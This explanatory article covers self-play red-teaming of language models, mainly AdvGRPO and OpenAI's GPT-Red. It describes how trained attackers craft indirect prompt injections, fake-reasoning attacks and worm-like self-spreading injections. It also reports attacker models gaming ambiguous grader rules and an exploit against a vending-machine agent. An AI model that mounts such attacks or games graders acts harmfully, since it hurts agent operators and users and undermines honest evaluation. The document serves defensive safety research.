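Paulus and colleagues found GRPO unstable, but *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) made it work with separate attacker and defender models. Its method, AdvGRPO, freezes the defender while updating the attacker for ten steps, then freezes the attacker and updates the defender. The judge scores several qualities, such as whether a reply is harmful and whether a prompt keeps to the assigned strategy. The algorithm normalizes each score separately so that none dominates.

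The attacker first trains alone against GPT-4.1. If it doesn't, the defender dominates, because deflecting weak attacks is easier than inventing strong ones. The defender's rewards then hardly vary, so it has little to learn from. During joint training, both sides' rewards fluctuated, then settled after about 500 steps. This is some evidence that the two sides don't cycle endlessly, although rewards can also settle when an attacker stops exploring.

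Training with a 14-billion-parameter attacker cut the success rate of stored jailbreaks against Qwen2.5-7B from 19% to 5% on HarmBench, from 86% to 21% on WildJailbreak and from 39% to 24% on DAN. The defender answered 94% of XSTest's harmless requests, down from 96%, and 89% of WildJailbreak's, down from 99%. Training with a smaller attacker produced a weaker defender. These figures can't be used to rank AdvGRPO against AdvGame, because the two teams scored replies differently and got different HarmBench success rates, 19% and 32%, for the same original model.

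Bullwinkel and colleagues also changed parts of the method one at a time, with three runs for each version. Switching sides after every step instead of every ten made little difference. Removing the attacker's head start raised the average success rate on WildJailbreak from 22% to 32%, but the runs varied so much that the size of this effect is uncertain.

The attacker's tactics still narrowed. Two remedies that keep its word choices varied did not prevent this, because an attacker can keep rewording the same tactic. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that the narrowing may explain the defender's weaker results on DAN. They propose rewarding new strategies or training against a varied pool of defenders, which is close to what OpenAI did with GPT-Red.

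### How OpenAI trained GPT-Red

GPT-Red is the largest published use of self-play for safety. OpenAI built most of GPT-Red's training environments from existing tasks that train its models to do ordinary work, such as searching the web, reading email and writing code.

Each round starts with a task, a defender and a place where an outsider could plausibly insert text, such as one search result or the body of an email. GPT-Red receives a goal, such as making the defender leak simulated private data or delete files. It usually also receives the user's latest message and the original content that it is allowed to change.

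GPT-Red drafts an attack and tries it on the defender. It receives judges' feedback and sometimes a full record of the defender's actions, often with the probabilities of the defender's tokens. It can revise and retest the attack a limited number of times before submitting a final version. The algorithm then discards the trial runs, inserts the final attack and lets the defender continue its task. GPT-Red receives a reward if the attack achieves its goal, and the defender receives one for resisting the attack and completing the user's task. Reinforcement learning then updates both models.

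A capable attacker benefits from testing drafts in sequence. OpenAI found that a prompted model with no attack training did better when it revised its attempts after each reply than when it made the same number of independent attempts. Hu and colleagues had found the opposite for PAIR and TAP with a seven-billion-parameter attacker, so the benefit probably depends on how well the attacker can use feedback.

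GPT-Red may change only one tool response or a set of unprivileged files, never the user's instructions, because an attacker that controlled the whole conversation could succeed easily without exposing a real weakness. Programs and language models check each attack against these limits, and sometimes check its length and format. Invalid attacks receive no reward. For jailbreaks, the checks also reject prompts that already contain the forbidden content and only ask for a translation, since the reply would give the user no new information.

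These checks don't remove every loophole. Some attackers in OpenAI's earlier experiments exploited ambiguous rules. In one case, the defender had instructions not to use certain symbols, so the attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, and the automatic grader counted the reply as a violation. OpenAI describes such tricks as common.

OpenAI trained GPT-Red starting from GPT-5.5, its best model at the time. The training used about as much computation as the reinforcement learning stage of a recent GPT-5 production model. OpenAI mixed in ordinary training tasks so that GPT-Red would keep following instructions and stay honest with its users.

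### Why one defender was not enough

In preliminary experiments with a single defender, the attacker often collapsed onto a narrow class of attacks. OpenAI therefore trained GPT-Red against many defenders, including its most robust earlier models. If one defender blocks the first of two tactics and another blocks the second, an attacker that uses only one tactic will fail against one of them. An attacker that tests each defender to find out which tactic works will do better.

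OpenAI tested whether this happened by training an early version of the attacker against nine frozen defenders and replaying the attacks it found against each one on the other eight. Attacks tailored to one defender often failed on the others. The attacker had apparently learned to look for weaknesses specific to each model, although the test didn't include an attacker trained against a single defender for comparison. Because the defenders were frozen, using several of them must have contributed to the variety of attacks, though self-play may also add to it.

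OpenAI also trained attackers against a defender that stayed unchanged. These attackers became good at attacking that defender, did worse against other defenders and were more likely to collapse. OpenAI did not publish the data behind this result, but the result fits what Liu and colleagues found with much smaller models.

A smaller experiment gives better evidence that self-play did not simply cycle through the same tactics. OpenAI tested attackers saved at different points in training against defenders saved at different points. Later attackers almost always did better than earlier ones against every defender, including the early defenders. If attackers had lost their old tactics, they would have done worse against the defenders they had once beaten. Defenders trained by self-play were also more robust than defenders trained against prompted attackers whose weights stayed fixed.

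### GPT-Red against people and a prompted model

OpenAI compared GPT-Red with people by recreating scenarios from a public prompt-injection contest, with GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and people in 13%, according to OpenAI's announcement. GPT-Red had not trained on these scenarios or goals.

Part of the gap comes from access to the target. When GPT-5.5 had to write a single attack without querying the target, it did about as well as people. It did much better when it could test its drafts, and GPT-Red did better still. OpenAI warns that the result doesn't show that GPT-Red is better than people in general, since people may think of scenarios or kinds of attack that it never tries.

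A second comparison tests the effect of training more directly by giving GPT-Red and a prompted GPT-5.5 the same tools to attack a coding agent. Both attempted ten data-theft tasks that were new to GPT-Red, with three runs each. They made similar progress on the easy tasks, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red continued to solve harder ones. GPT-Red also used fewer tokens overall.

GPT-Red started from GPT-5.5's weights, so comparing the two is a fairly clean test of what training adds to a strong general model. The results favour training for hard tasks, though ten tasks against one agent is a small sample. GPT-5.5's safety training may also have made it a weaker attacker. The token counts leave out the compute used to train GPT-Red, which OpenAI could spread over all the attacks it needed for training GPT-5.6.

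OpenAI also tried GPT-Red on a working system, an AI agent from Andon Labs that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red received a description of the agent and a close simulation to practise on. Its attack carried over to the real agent, where it achieved all three of its goals: it cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, got the agent to order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancelled another customer's order. An outsider would have to build a comparable simulation first, and this test covered only one agent.

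### What GPT-5.6 gained

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6 and then tested the new model in several ways. Their results differ widely.

| Test | Attacks | Result for GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect injection exercise | New attacks by GPT-Red, which could query the model | Under 4% succeeded |
| Direct injections | GPT-Red's attacks in held-out environments | 0.05% succeeded |
| Fake reasoning, a class that imitates the model's own thoughts | Stored attacks of a kind GPT-Red found | Resisted 96%, up from 5% for GPT-5.1 |
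| Held-out sets | Strong stored attacks, unseen datasets and an unseen domain | Resisted over 50% on each, and up to 89% |
| Public contest | Stored attacks written by people | Resisted all |

The held-out sets are harder partly because OpenAI ranked GPT-Red's stored attacks by success rate, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. It also left all coding tasks with elevated tool use out of this training. GPT-5.6 resisted over half of the held-out attacks, which shows that the training generalized, but many strong attacks still worked. Some apparent failures come from errors in the labels or rewards, but OpenAI doesn't say how many.

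GPT-Red finished training before it generated the attacks for GPT-5.6. It could adapt its prompts to the new model during the test exercise, but OpenAI doesn't describe retraining its weights against that model. GPT-5.6 had therefore trained against an attacker that had trained only against earlier models. A full test by the previous section's standard would train a new attacker against GPT-5.6 itself. People wrote the contest attacks before GPT-5.6 existed, so they couldn't tailor them to it.

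The comparison with older models also can't isolate GPT-Red's effect, because GPT-5.6 differs from GPT-5.1 in many other ways and OpenAI had used weaker versions of GPT-Red on several models in between. OpenAI says that ordinary capabilities were unaffected and that it checked for excessive refusals. The tests ran without the safeguards around the finished product, so a real attacker should succeed less often than in the tests.

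Most of the evidence concerns prompt injection. OpenAI says that GPT-Red had less training on images, attacks over several turns and jailbreaks that seek forbidden content. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details GPT-Red, an AI that attacks its own models* (2026), the company plans to keep using human testers for conversational and image attacks. Resisting injected instructions is also different from refusing a determined user, and the UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for cyber requests to GPT-5.6.

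### Who gains from better attackers

Unlike an outsider, a developer can read the target's reasoning and token probabilities, attack without risking an account ban, and delay a release until it has fixed the flaws it finds. It can also afford far more training. Paulus and colleagues limited each AdvGame run to 48 hours on 16 data-centre GPUs, while OpenAI spent as much on GPT-Red as on a major stage of a production model.

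The outsider moves last and needs only one success. Suppose a model has m weaknesses. The developer finds and fixes each with probability c, and an outsider independently finds each with probability o. The chance that the outsider finds at least one that the developer missed is

$$1-\big(1-(1-c)\,o\big)^m.$$

Suppose a model has 100 weaknesses, of which the developer finds 90% and an outsider finds 10%. The outsider then has a 63% chance of finding at least one that the developer missed. If the developer finds 99%, the chance falls to about 10%. These figures are invented, but they show why a developer can be much better at finding attacks and still miss one that an outsider finds. The outsider's chance is lower if both sides tend to find the same weaknesses, and higher if the developer's attacker has narrowed to a few tactics.

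A single successful attack could also do more harm as agents pass messages to one another. Cross (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*, reports that GPT-Red found injections that spread like a computer worm in simulated environments, where agents copied the injected text into their own emails and files. OpenAI saw no effects outside the simulation and plans to train future models against such injections. Cross also reports that outside commentators advise limiting which agents can write to other systems, which would help even if an injection gets through.

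OpenAI expects the balance to improve with each generation, because a more robust model gives the next attacker a better opponent to learn from. That may hold for a while, but an attacker with a success rate of 0.05% would have few successes to learn from. Easier defenders in the population could supply some of the missing training signal, as the weakened copies did in Auto-RT. Howe and colleagues found that extra defensive compute brings diminishing returns, which is another reason for caution, although they tested searches rather than trained attackers.

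For now, self-play probably gives large developers an advantage over outsiders who attack their newest models. Older models don't benefit in the same way, and neither do products from companies that can't afford such training. GPT-Red could break nearly every model it faced up to GPT-5.5, so an outsider with a comparable attacker would seriously threaten systems that still use those models.

### Whether to publish trained attackers

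OpenAI keeps GPT-Red internal and separate from the models it deploys, so that malicious users can't get GPT-Red's abilities. The case for this is strong because publishing the weights would spare those users the cost of training an attacker. GPT-Red also works on targets and in settings it never trained on, so patching one product wouldn't make it harmless.

Withholding the model doesn't stop others from finding the same attacks. The Next Web reports in *OpenAI built an AI super-hacker to break its own models* that fake reasoning was a class of attack the GPT-Red team had never seen. But OpenAI writes in its paper that Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell discovered it independently at about the same time. Secrecy may give the developer some time to fix a weakness, but it may not keep the weakness hidden for long.

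Secrecy also makes OpenAI's results hard to check. Nobody outside the company can run GPT-Red on GPT-5.6 or a competitor's model to test whether the low success rates reflect a strong defence or an attacker that misses weaknesses. Sharing an attacker makes fair comparisons possible. For example, Bullwinkel and colleagues ran SEMA's trained attacker on the same requests as their own, and found that it did slightly better than theirs on AdvBench and worse on HarmBench. Smaller developers could also use a shared attacker to harden their models without paying to train one.

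Liu and colleagues acknowledge that people could misuse Self-RedTeam's attacks against less secure models, but argue that defence requires finding weaknesses first. Paulus and colleagues recommend keeping attack prompts, training records and model weights in controlled settings for authorized testing.

Whether to release an attacker probably depends on what it can do and what it adds to public methods. Releasing a small attacker that breaks only old research models gives malicious users little and lets other researchers check the results. An attacker like GPT-Red is a poor candidate for open release, but OpenAI could let approved outsiders submit models or defences for it to attack and publish the success rates. The outsiders could then check OpenAI's claims without receiving the weights, though they would have to trust OpenAI to run the attacker at full strength.
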